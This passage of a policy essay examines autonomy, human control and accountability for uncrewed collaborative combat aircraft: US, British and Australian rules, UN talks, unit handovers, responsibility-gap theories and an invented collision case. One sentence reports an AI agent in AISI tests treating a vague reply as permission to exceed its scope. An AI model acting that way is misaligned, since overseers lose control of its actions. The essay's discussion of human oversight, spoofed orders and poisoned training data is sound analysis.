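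Today's CCAs probably don't need this review, because an operator must approve each shot and the directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode. It also exempts some supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, provided they engage equipment rather than people. A CCA that shot down missiles aimed at an F-22 might qualify, even if its software chose each target while the pilot supervised. In a mixed force, the presence of a crew can therefore make it easier to give an uncrewed system more autonomy.

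Software updates are harder to classify. Under the directive, a modified autonomous weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved. The directive sets no numerical threshold, so an air force could judge each of twelve monthly updates to be minor and end the year with a jet that behaves quite differently from the one its officials approved. The directive does require the services to watch for changes that call for more testing.

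Human Rights Watch objected in 2023 that the directive doesn't bind the CIA, which has used armed drones, and urged the Pentagon to limit its use of waivers.

### New orders in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) says the update should ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The deadline passed on 3 September, but the Pentagon did not appear to have published an update by early December. CFR's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the memorandum makes the military chain of command, rather than an outside regulator, accountable for AI. This makes it more important to know who is in that chain when an aircraft passes between units.

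The Pentagon had already approved new targeting doctrine in April without announcing it, according to a Bloomberg report that Mail.ru summarised in Russian. The new doctrine describes systems in which AI can start an action while a person monitors it, whereas the earlier doctrine had a person start the action. This shifts from a human in the loop towards a human on the loop. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human checks. It is compatible with the stricter CCA rule on releasing weapons, but anyone who wanted to relax that rule could now cite the general doctrine.

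In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, a change that could also affect who commands uncrewed units. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command should reach an initial capability by 1 October 2027, and that officials planned to send the president their choice of commander by 7 January. Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will also set up its own component.

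The command remains a concept, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The president can create it under existing law, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander, and some of the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. The mission statement that Vincent quotes is mainly about building and sustaining uncrewed forces, and it doesn't settle who would command a CCA in combat beside an F-22 from another command.

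### British and Australian rules

Britain's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), covers much more than the American directive. It applies to AI throughout the Ministry of Defence, so it would cover a planning agent as well as a weapon. It puts into practice five principles the ministry adopted in 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, reducing bias and harm, and reliability. Senior officers in the main parts of the ministry are responsible for making sure projects follow them.

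British policy also requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That phrase is as open to interpretation as the American "appropriate levels of human judgment", and neither sets a minimum time or amount of information for the person deciding. The American directive is more specific about which officials must approve an autonomous weapon, while the British rules cover more of the software that could influence an attack before anyone fires.

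Australia's 2024 doctrine on command separates command from control. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) quotes the doctrine's five elements of command: responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership. Control is a narrower authority over part of the activities of other units, including units the commander does not normally command, and it mostly concerns carrying out orders.

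Suppose a Navy squadron lends a CCA to an Air Force pilot for an hour. The squadron's commander remains responsible for the aircraft and its maintenance, and can recall it. The pilot can tell it where to patrol but can't give it to someone else or keep it for the next day's mission. American doctrine has a similar category called "tactical control", which is limited authority over the movements a task requires.

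### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats adopted the phrase "meaningful human control" because they feared weapons that might operate unsupervised over a wide area for long periods. Hepworth and colleagues list four elements that existing definitions share. Operators need enough training and information to make sound decisions, and they need the means and time to intervene. The system must be well tested and behave predictably, and someone must be accountable at every stage of its life cycle.

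In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control. The first, "tracking", requires the system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation. For example, if the presence of civilians is a reason not to attack, the system must hold back when civilians are there. The second, "tracing", requires that the system's actions be traceable to at least one person who helps design or use it, understands what it can do, and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

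The loss of the Tornado in 2003 shows why a person's approval may satisfy neither condition. The Patriot computer's broad criteria did not track the crew's reasons for firing. Tracing is also difficult because the crew had not learned about that weakness.

The two conditions also don't require a working radio link. A CCA that reliably broke off its attack whenever a friendly aircraft entered its line of fire might satisfy them even if no pilot could intervene.

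### The case for meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues think control is the wrong aim for capable machines. If a person has to oversee each action, a force loses much of the speed it bought the machine for, and an enemy can jam the link that oversight requires. They propose that the commander set the purpose and limits of a mission and let the machine choose its actions within them. This is mission command, which has its roots in the nineteenth-century Prussian army and is now NATO's official command philosophy.

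Kate Devitt, who introduced the term "meaningful human command" to this debate in 2023, proposed a more limited arrangement in which commanders would authorise well-defined actions in advance for a range of situations, much as patients leave instructions for future medical care. Devitt's version is easier to test because testers can compare the machine's actions with the authorised list.

Part of the disagreement over control is about definitions. Hepworth and colleagues define meaningful human control as direct oversight by someone who can intervene. Their objections are strong against that definition but much weaker against one based on tracking and tracing, which allows a machine to act alone.

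Their proposal depends on whether machines can do what mission command requires of a subordinate. They reproduce ratings from a 2020 study by Bunker. The table below combines those ratings with invented CCA examples.

| Principle of mission command | Can a machine meet it? | What this could mean for a CCA |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Yes | It flies a patrol and detects aircraft as well as its tests require |
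| Risk acceptance | Yes | It accepts a 20% chance of being shot down to protect a crewed fighter |
| Shared understanding | In some contexts | It has the pilot's map and target list, but may not register why one target matters more |
| Commander's intent | In some contexts | It guards a tanker, but may chase a retreating fighter and leave the tanker exposed |
| Mission orders | In some contexts | It can carry out "patrol this area", but may miss what a broader order implies |
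| Disciplined initiative | In some contexts | It finds a new route when one closes, but may cross a boundary that nobody thought to state |
| Mutual trust | No | The pilot can gain confidence in the jet, but the jet can't trust the pilot |

Even the "yes" for risk acceptance is doubtful. Software can estimate a 20% chance of loss and compare it with a limit, but a human commander still has to accept that risk by deciding that losing the aircraft would be worth it.

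The four mixed ratings are a bigger problem for the proposal. Hepworth and colleagues accept that machines handle simple orders better than broad missions with many implied tasks. But a pilot can usually supervise simple orders easily, so mission command would save the most attention on broad missions, where the machine is most likely to misunderstand its orders. AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra give some reason for caution about disciplined initiative, since the agent sometimes treated a vague automated reply as permission to exceed its scope.

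Critics can also reply that looser control may leave a commander with only nominal command. If a CCA makes every urgent decision while out of contact, its commander still has responsibility, authority and accountability, but no longer makes the decisions that Australian doctrine treats as central to a commander's work. A human lieutenant may also act out of sight, but can recognise and refuse an unlawful order and can be punished for misconduct.

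Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, can imagine AI determining which targets to hit. But he said people would need confidence that it would deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered", according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). Trainers could test that confidence before an exercise by describing 20 situations to a commander, asking what the CCA would do in each, and checking the answers in a simulator. A commander who got half of them wrong would be giving orders without knowing their effects.

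Hepworth and colleagues report that Lushenko and Sparrow found American cadets more willing to deploy in teams where people directed the robots than in teams where machines gave the directions. The cadets were stating a preference about a hypothetical deployment, so the finding is weak evidence about which arrangement would work better.

Hepworth and colleagues also say it would be hard to name a successfully deployed, fully autonomous weapon, and they consider the fears behind meaningful human control largely theoretical. Just Security gives a possible counterexample, the V2U attack drone, which Russia deployed in February 2025 and Ukrainian intelligence described as autonomous. It can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator, even where radio control is impossible. If so, the fear of unsupervised weapons is no longer only theoretical, but the report comes from the intelligence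 service of a country at war with Russia and needs independent confirmation.

### What the UN talks decided

Diplomats have also moved away from the phrase "meaningful human control". Hepworth and colleagues note that the UN expert group on autonomous weapons now uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The new phrase combines the American preference for judgment with the campaigners' demand for control. It could suit both a missile battery with seconds to react and a patrol with time to wait for a pilot. But two governments could accept it while expecting very different things from their operators.

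The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In September 2026 the experts agreed on the elements of a possible instrument without settling whether it would be legally binding, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, citing a Washington Post article, reported that the two countries had earlier secured the removal of the words "predictably" and "reliably" and of a requirement for a person to verify a target identified by AI before a strike.

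The last change is striking because the Pentagon lists reliability among its own AI principles and requires weapons to "function as anticipated" in realistic conditions. American negotiators may have had legal objections to the wording. But a government can also revise its own policy much more easily than an international commitment.

The convention's review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November, gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) had called for a one-year mandate to negotiate binding rules.

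About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. Support was wider at the UN General Assembly, where 163 states backed a committee resolution in October. In News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross said the conference had missed an opportunity. The existing laws of war still apply to these weapons, but for at least the next two years the convention is unlikely to add a rule on how a person must supervise them.

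### A handover in four steps

Trevithick reports that the American services want their operators to be able to exchange control of drones during a mission. Suppose a Navy crew launches an armed CCA from a carrier and an Air Force F-22 pilot takes control of it. The pilot approves an attack on one enemy aircraft, then jamming cuts the link. Twelve minutes later, a Marine ground station makes contact with the CCA.

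| Step | Who holds authority | What the units must pass on | Where the public rules are silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Navy launches the CCA | The Navy commander has command and the launch crew has control | Orders, permitted area, fuel, weapons, known faults and software version | Whether a pilot trained on one software version may direct another |
| The F-22 pilot takes over | The Navy commander keeps command; the commander of the joint operation gives the pilot tactical control | Targets already approved, who may approve more, and what the jet will do if it loses its link | Whether an earlier operator's approval survives the handover |
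| The link fails | Command is unchanged, but nobody can exercise control | The pilot must warn other units and give the jet's last known position and orders | How long the pilot's approval lasts, and who must warn nearby crews |
| The Marines make contact | The Marines have a working link but no authority until a commander or an earlier plan gives it to them | What the jet did while out of contact, its remaining weapons, and which approvals still stand | Whether the Marines may give an emergency order first, and who prevails if the F-22's link returns |

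The assignments of authority follow from the general difference between command and control. Directive 3000.09 sets no procedure for handovers. War on the Rocks reports that Air Combat Command, which prepares the Air Force's fighter units, has drafted three volumes of operating manuals for CCAs. The drafts may fill some of these gaps.

The most dangerous thing to leave unclear is whether the pilot's approval of a target still holds after communications are lost. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform from choosing new targets after losing communications. The 2023 version still limits semi-autonomous weapons to targets that an operator has selected. Neither rule stops the CCA from continuing to pursue the aircraft the pilot chose. In those twelve minutes, the CCA could travel 100 miles at 500 miles per hour, and the target might by then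 be flying among friendly aircraft.

Commanders could reduce this risk by limiting every approval to a set time and area. A short time limit protects friendly crews, but it also lets an enemy save a target by jamming the link until the approval expires. The right limit therefore depends on how many friendly aircraft are likely to enter the area, which the commander of the whole operation should judge.

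The Marines' position calls for different rules for stopping and for attacking. Any unit that can prove its identity could be allowed to order the jet to hold fire or turn away, while only the assigned controller could approve a target. Units would need to prove their identity because an enemy might pose as the third unit. US Senator Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how it was balancing rapid adoption against the risk of foreign manipulation designed to cause friendly fire. Even an order to turn away could be harmful if an enemy sent it, since it would remove a CCA protecting a crewed fighter.

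The F-22's link to the uncrewed jet could also return just as the Marines take over. If both units believed they were in control, the uncrewed jet might receive contradictory orders. Worse, each unit might assume the other was watching it. The McCain's crew were similarly confused about which station was steering, even though they were all aboard the same ship.

### A manual for supervising agents

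In War on the Rocks, the test pilot who overrode a CCA's wrong turn proposes a single guide to supervising agents, whatever aircraft they fly. The Air Force already publishes guides to flight test and medical evacuation that apply to many types of aircraft. With such a guide, if an agent began cutting corners on patrol, the service could tell every squadron how to judge that behaviour without rewriting each aircraft's manual.

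The manual would rate tasks by their difficulty for the agent and give the risk as a probability. It would also account for how much attention the operator can spare and explain how the operator's responsibility changes with conditions. Combat crews would have the final say on the categories.

The pilot rejects three alternatives. The first is for senior leaders to tell units how to use agents in combat, but the pilot thinks the people doing the fighting should decide what is useful. The second is a warning in aircraft manuals to expect the unexpected, which is too vague to help anyone. The third is for the Pentagon to amend Directive 3000.09, which is too general to set limits on particular parts of a system.

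Such a manual could use probabilities to set when an operator should intervene, depending on where the aircraft is flying. Let p be the chance that a surprising manoeuvre is a fault, H the harm from letting a fault continue, and M the harm from stopping a sound manoeuvre. The operator should intervene when pH is greater than (1 − p)M, which means when p is greater than M/(H + M). Near a crewed fighter, H might be 100 times M, which puts the threshold at about 1%. Over an empty test range, H might be only twice M, which raises it to about 33%.

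Nobody yet has the data to calculate the manual's probabilities. By the 3/n rule, showing that fewer than 1% of a certain kind of surprise are faults would take about 300 cases with no faults. Until that data exists, the probabilities would be expert guesses, and printing them as percentages might give crews too much confidence in them.

Squadrons would still need the aircraft's own manual as well as the agent's, and a rule for cases where the two conflict. Two jets can run the same agent but differ in weight, turning speed and fuel, so a manoeuvre that is safe in one could be dangerous in the other. The YFQ-42A's crash had nothing to do with its mission autonomy, so a guide to the agent alone would not have helped anyone supervising that flight.

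A more basic objection is that teaching pilots to tolerate surprises could make them less willing to intervene. The pilot worries that crews under stress will reject anything they don't understand, which would waste much of what an agent can do. But a pilot evading a missile has no time to work out whether a turn is a good move or a malfunction. For that situation, the manual would need a default simple enough to remember, such as stopping any unexpected turn towards a crewed aircraft and analysing it after landing.

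## Arguments about who answers for harm

A simple default for stopping unexpected turns won't prevent every collision, and when one happens, people will ask who is to blame. Investigators of a collision involving an older aircraft can usually look for a crew's mistake or a broken part, but some philosophers think there may be nobody who can fairly be blamed when an agent chooses its own manoeuvres.

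### The responsibility gap, premise by premise

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, made the argument about learning machines in general:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could choose among alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual settles who has control. Operators who follow it can predict what the machine will do, so they answer for the result. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer answers.
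3. A machine that learns in use changes the rules it acts on, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict it.
4. Neither has enough control to answer for what the machine does, and nobody else has more.

Matthias imagines a Mars rover that learns from video images which ground is easy to cross and then drives into a hole. The operator gave no such command. The programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the rover acted on experience it gathered on Mars.

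The third premise fits military jets less well. The X-62A's engineers updated its agents between flights, so they could test each version before it flew. But Matthias points out that nobody can read what a neural network has learned, so people have to infer it from the network's behaviour in tests. He concedes that a manufacturer may be at fault for selling a learning machine without proper warnings. This shifts attention from what the machine did to what people knew when they sold or bought it.

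Accidents without a culprit are nothing new, and Matthias notes that societies spread their cost through taxes and insurance. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, thought that this would not do in war. He imagined an uncrewed aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, perhaps because guarding them would cost too much. He then argued as follows:

1. A war can be just only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it. Otherwise an army treats its enemies like vermin, and their relatives never learn who killed them or why.
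2. The programmers can't fairly answer for the bombing if they disclosed the weapon's limits, or if it made a choice they could not foresee. Sparrow compares them to the parents of children who have left home.
3. The commander can't fairly answer for it if the weapon really chose its own target, because the commander's orders did not determine that choice.
4. The machine can't answer for it, because punishment requires something that can suffer.
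5. Using such a weapon is therefore wrong.

Sparrow did not think this applied to the weapons of 2007, which he compared to long-range artillery. Today's CCAs, whose operators approve each shot, are closer to those weapons than to his imagined bomber. He expected human approval to avoid the problem only for a while, because combat would become too fast for people and enemies would attack the radio links. He also saw a version of the problem that approval doesn't remove. If software labels an aircraft hostile and the pilot fires because of the label, as the Patriot crews did, the pilot makes the final decision, but the more important judgment, that the aircraft is hostile, came from the software.

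### What critics reply

The simplest reply is that whoever sends a weapon into action accepts the risk that it will go wrong. Sparrow finds this an odd way to treat a "smart" weapon, because it equates the machine's choices with a shell landing off target. But a commander who sends a CCA to patrol beside crewed fighters controls how many people it can endanger, even without controlling its turns. The reply is strongest when the commander knows the size of the risk. Artillery officers have tables showing how widely their shells scatter, but by the 3/n rule, it will be years before anyone has comparable figures for a CCA's decisions.

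Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do, which they call a "blank check". This goes some way to meeting Sparrow's worry about fairness, since a general who volunteers has less to complain about than one who gets the blame unasked. However, blame is only part of what people want from responsibility. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on people who work with robot swarms, lists four gaps:

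- nobody deserves the blame (culpability)
- nobody involved can explain the decision (moral accountability)
- citizens get no explanation from their institutions (public accountability)
- nobody is aware, able or motivated enough to prevent the harm (active responsibility)

A "blank check," in which a general accepts blame in advance for whatever an autonomous jet does, fills the culpability gap and might motivate the general to order more tests. But it doesn't explain why the jet made a harmful turn, and the general may have retired by the time that happens.

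Others say that many people can share responsibility, but there is a formal limit on how neatly they can do so. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) describes a result by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees about groups whose members judge options separately against several criteria. If such a group never leaves an outcome without someone responsible, and never fragments responsibility (roughly, splits it so that different people answer for different parts), then one member must be deciding everything. An air force doesn't make decisions quite this way, so the theorem applies only loosely. But it suggests that a force which spreads decisions among engineers, officials and pilots will have to accept either some gaps in responsibility or some fragmentation. Fragmentation is the better choice, provided each person knows which part they answer for.

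Armed forces also have long experience with subordinates they can't fully predict. An officer answers for training a platoon and giving it lawful orders, while a soldier who murders a prisoner answers for the murder. When the subordinate is a machine, only the officer's share of the responsibility remains. Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who make real choices but can't bear full moral responsibility for them, and whose commanders don't fully control them.

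*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, published in the same journal as Sparrow's article, rejects his argument as flawed and holds that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle. One argument against Sparrow is that either the machine makes genuine decisions and should be able to answer for them, or it only carries out what people built into it and those people should answer. Sparrow uses child soldiers to argue that something can fall between these two cases. Present CCAs are far less independent than a child, so they can be judged without settling that dispute. For them, the harder problem is working out which of many people knew enough to act.

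### The operator as a dog handler

Wood proposes that one person answer for harm. He models the operator of an opaque military AI system on the handler of a combat dog, because a good handler can rely on the dog without understanding its brain and still expects it to misbehave sometimes. He rejects comparing such systems to child soldiers, partly because children at war are more unpredictable than any lawful weapon could be.

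Long before a mission, handlers would watch the system in training, learn what data it trained on, and try to trick or break it. In the field, an officer could order a handler to carry out a task with the system, but the handler would judge whether the law of war allowed its use there. The handler would also have to halt a strike that put civilians at too much risk. Afterwards, handlers would help technicians find faults and have a say in any retraining. In return for this influence, they would answer for what the system does.

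The proposal's main strength is that it gives someone a reason to prevent harm before it happens. Its main weakness is that software products differ from dogs, and Wood acknowledges some of these differences.

A dog changes little from one day to the next, but a supplier can change a jet's software overnight from another continent. Suppose a pilot needs ten hours in a simulator to get used to each version. Monthly updates would then require 120 hours a year, before the pilot has practised anything else. A force that can't spare the time would have to update less often or accept pilots who aren't used to the current version.

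A wrong turn by one CCA may reveal a fault in all 500, because they run copies of the same software, whereas a handler whose dog bites the wrong person learns only about that dog. Wood notes that networked systems can spread a mistake across many platforms, and concludes that handlers must supervise them more closely. But a handler who grounds one jet leaves 499 flying, so someone above the handlers needs the authority to ground every jet running a given software version. Shared software also helps pilots, since a pilot who knows a version can fly with any jet that runs it.

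Wood wants to prevent handlers from growing too attached to their machines. He cites press accounts of one bomb-disposal soldier who had tears in his eyes when he brought in a damaged robot, and another who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover one. He would make the program the handler's partner, so that a force could lose the aircraft without the handler feeling that a comrade had died.

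The software supplier's role is the most serious difficulty. A breeder has little to do with a dog after selling it, but a supplier may keep the training data, write the updates and treat both as trade secrets. Wood lists poisoned training data, which an enemy has tampered with, among the ways AI fails differently from an animal. A pilot without access to the data cannot check for it. Pilots who borrow a CCA from another squadron for an hour are worse off still, like handlers given a dog they don't know. Wood offers only a sketch and leaves such institutional questions to later work. Until someone answers them, handlers could be held responsible even though they lack the knowledge that was supposed to justify it.

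### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls that position a moral crumple zone, after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) analyses several well-known accidents with automated systems and the press coverage that followed. In a moral crumple zone, people protect the reputation of the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", according to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers. Memex's *This morning’s Observer column* applies the term to the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France jet and the safety driver in an Uber test car.

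Famous accidents are good evidence that operators can take more than their share of the blame, but not of how often this happens, because researchers pick these cases for what they illustrate. Operators can also be blamed too much even when they made real mistakes.

Several features of a mixed force make it easy to blame the human operator for a machine's failure. A pilot or controller is always named on the mission record. The phrase "human in the loop" implies that a person can overrule the machine, although Elish warned that sharing control complicates accountability, in a talk described by the University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’*. A pilot leading several collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) may have little attention to spare for each. The manufacturer and the service also have reasons to prefer a finding of "pilot error" to one of "design fault".

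Investigators could check whether a supervisor really had control by putting 20 similar pilots through the same events in a simulator. If 18 of them also fail to stop the jet, the fault lies more with the job than with the supervisor.

### What the law can do

Moral and legal responsibility can come apart, and the law itself has several separate branches.

**State responsibility.** Under international law, a state answers for what its armed forces do, whichever soldier or machine did it. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) cites Rebecca Crootof's proposal for "war torts", which would make states answer for harm caused by autonomous weapons when no individual has committed a crime. This approach does not require proof of a guilty mind, but it governs what one state owes another, so it offers nothing to an American crew hit by an American drone. The paper warns that a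 state could also keep all the evidence needed to establish its responsibility and show none of it to its own citizens.

**A commander's criminal liability.** A commander who deliberately uses a machine to attack civilians commits a war crime, as with any other weapon. Cases in which the commander did not intend such an attack are more difficult. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, makes commanders liable for crimes by forces under their control if they knew, or "should have known", about them and failed to act. (The United States has not joined the court.) A machine can't form criminal intent, so there may be no underlying crime for the commander to have prevented. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* adds that a machine acting very fast may give no warning before the harm, and that Blaškić, the leading case on what commanders must know, weighs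 against extending the rule to such cases.

The paper also describes how a commander may authorise a system long before it attacks and later deny knowing what it would do. Near-miss reports make that denial harder, because a commander who has read about similar errors can hardly claim that another was unexpected. But this also gives a careless commander a reason not to ask for the reports.

**Claims against the US government.** Under the Feres doctrine, which the Supreme Court created in 1950, members of the armed forces can't sue the government for injuries "incident to" their service. Courts have read this broadly. In 2021 a civilian government employee, distracted by her phone, drove a van into the path of Staff Sergeant Cameron Beck as he rode home for lunch at a Missouri air base. Beck died and the driver pleaded guilty to criminal negligence, but the courts dismissed Beck's widow's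 claim. When the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, *Beck v. United States*, Justice Sotomayor (2025) called Feres hard to justify but left any change to Congress.

The doctrine's defenders give three reasons: the special federal relationship between soldiers and the government, the disability and death benefits that soldiers' families already receive, and the harm to discipline if judges second-guessed military decisions. The discipline argument was weak when applied to a traffic accident. It would be much stronger if a CCA killed a pilot on a mission, so the family's claim would almost certainly fail. Congress could make an exception, as it did in 2019 when it provided payments for some military medical malpractice.

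**Claims against the manufacturer.** In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the father of a Marine who drowned after a helicopter crash sued over an escape hatch that opened outward. The court held that state law could not require a different hatch, because the government's contract had specified this one. Under the *Boyle* test, a manufacturer has a defence if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer warned the government of the dangers.

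The government contractor defense is hard to apply to software that learns. The government can specify the angle of a hatch, but it is more likely to tell a supplier what an agent must achieve than how a neural network should reach each decision. The Court in Boyle gave the example of an air conditioner for which the government specifies only the cooling capacity. The maker can still be liable for leaving out a safety feature, because the contract did not prevent it from adding one.

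The U.S. Supreme Court relied on that example in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). Winston Hencely, a soldier, suffered brain injuries in 2016 when an employee of a Fluor subcontractor set off a suicide bomb at Bagram Airfield. The Court held by six votes to three that federal law did not bar his negligence claim, because the government had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct he complained of. The case was about supervising staff rather than designing equipment, and the Court did not decide whether Fluor was liable. But the ruling makes it harder for a CCA supplier to argue that working for the military in a war zone is a defence in itself. The dissenting justices feared that contractors would defend themselves by challenging military decisions in court.

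### Finding the cause and assigning the blame

Armed forces investigate accidents for two purposes that can conflict. A safety investigation aims to prevent the next accident. The US Air Force generally promises witnesses in these investigations that it won't use their statements to punish them, so that a mechanic will admit to forgetting a bolt. An accountability investigation collects evidence for discipline, compensation and public explanation, so witnesses have good reason to be careful about what they say.

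Separating the two inquiries is useful with AI because the most valuable witness may be an engineer who remembers dismissing a warning. If the engineer tells only the safety board, the other inquiry has to discover this independently. Good records matter more here than witnesses' memories because both inquiries can use flight data, software and test results, which don't depend on someone risking their career to speak.

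Whoever assigns blame may have a stake in the result. The Army's inquiry into the Bagram bombing held Fluor primarily responsible because of its lax supervision, and Hencely relied on that finding in his lawsuit. But the Army itself had cleared the bomber to work on the base, knowing he had once been involved with the Taliban. An air force investigating its own CCA would face the same temptation to focus on the contractor or the pilot.

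### An invented collision

In an invented case, an F-22 pilot is supervising two uncrewed jets, one of which is patrolling a rectangular area. The mission commander closes a corner of the rectangle to that jet so that returning crewed fighters can pass through, which leaves it an L-shaped area. The jet's next two waypoints are both permitted and lie on either side of the new inner corner, 3 miles and 4 miles from it, but the straight line between them runs for 5 miles through the closed airspace. The jet takes that line because it is 2 miles shorter than going around the corner. After 18 seconds at 500 miles per hour, it hits an F-16 and kills the pilot.

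The F-16 had stayed at least a mile inside the closed airspace, as its orders required, but the shortcut went up to 1.7 miles outside it. The uncrewed jet's software checked the boundary only at the waypoints. That is enough in a rectangle, where a straight line between two points inside can't leave the area, but in an L-shaped area such a line can cross the boundary.

The F-22 pilot knew the boundary had changed and saw on her tablet that the jet had accepted it. The tablet showed both waypoints in green but did not draw the path between them. She was talking to a tanker during the 18 seconds. She could have ordered the jet to circle until the fighters had passed, but nothing in her training suggested that she should.

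The mission commander knew an uncrewed jet was working next to the new route. He didn't know how its software checked boundaries, but he could still have sent the fighters through at an altitude 3,000 feet higher, or kept them out until the jet reported its new path.

The official who certified the software had a test report showing 400 boundary changes without a violation. An appendix mentioned that the boundary was a rectangle after every change. By the 3/n rule, the tests put the violation rate for rectangles below 0.75% with 95% confidence, but they did not cover other shapes. She could have approved the software for rectangles only.

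An engineer at the company that developed it had reported the weakness fourteen months earlier. His manager rated it minor, because the customer used rectangular areas, and nobody told the Air Force. Checking the whole path would have taken a few days' work.

The policy-maker had promised a squadron by a certain date. He could have moved the date, but he cut a month of tests with changing airspace to meet it, even though a briefing paper had warned him that these were the only tests of their kind.

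This case has no responsibility gap. The developer and the certifying official deserve most of the blame because they had the most information and time. The policy-maker knew less about the fault but removed the best chance of finding it. The commander missed a simple precaution. The pilot had the least control, yet she is the person who would absorb the blame as a moral crumple zone. Wood's account would also make her answerable, although a handler who had tried to break the system in training might have drawn an L.

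If a neural network had learned to cut corners and nobody had seen it do so, there would have been no engineer's report. The developer would be less to blame, and Matthias's argument would be somewhat stronger. But the official would still have approved the software for shapes that nobody had tested, and the policy-maker would still have cut the tests. The responsibility gap would cover only the faults that reasonable testing would not have revealed.

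The legal result is quite different from the moral one. Feres would stop the F-16 pilot's family from suing the government. The family could probably sue the company, because it had failed to warn the Air Force and the contract required the jet to stay inside its area without specifying how. If the company had given a proper warning and the Air Force had then specified waypoint-only checks, Boyle would probably protect the company, and the family would receive benefits but have nobody to sue. A war crimes charge would make no sense, because nobody attacked anyone.

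### The same collision ten years later

Suppose instead that the accident happens after ten years of monthly updates. Engineers fixed the boundary check in the second year, but a new supplier brought the fault back in the eighth when it rewrote the route planner. The engineer who first noticed the problem has retired. If officers change posts every two and a half years, four people have held each post.

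If each update changed the jet's behaviour in a random 1% of situations, 120 updates would change it at least once in about 70% of situations (1 − 0.99¹²⁰). Comparing each version only with the previous one would miss most of that change.

| Person | What ten years have changed | Records an investigator would need |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising pilot | Learned on an earlier version, with a different display | Versions the pilot trained on; a recording of the screen; orders sent and received, with times |
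| Mission commander | Follows an airspace procedure written for the original software | The closure order; each aircraft's reply; past near misses and who read them |
| Certifying official | Inherited the approval from three predecessors | Every approval, with its limits and test conditions; comparisons with the last fully tested version |
| Developer | A different company, with none of the original engineers | The exact software that flew; its training data; old fault reports, the fixes and the tests that guarded them |
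| Policy-maker | Inherited the schedule and the budget | Warnings received, tests cancelled and the reasons given |

The present official can't be at fault for what a predecessor hid. But the duty to know the software's limits comes with the post, and an official who never asked for the old approvals has failed in that duty. The new supplier's share of the blame depends on whether anyone gave it the old fault report. If the Air Force had the report and didn't pass it on, much of the new supplier's blame moves to the Air Force. If the first company kept the report as its own property, whoever signed the contract that allowed this is partly at fault.

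Investigators would also need to run the same software the aircraft flew with, on the same computer or a faithful imitation, and give it the same boundary change. They could then run older versions until they found the one in which the shortcut first appeared. That would identify the update, the people who approved it and the tests available to them at the time. For this to work, the Air Force would have to require suppliers to hand over a complete copy of each version on delivery, because a company may no longer exist ten years later.
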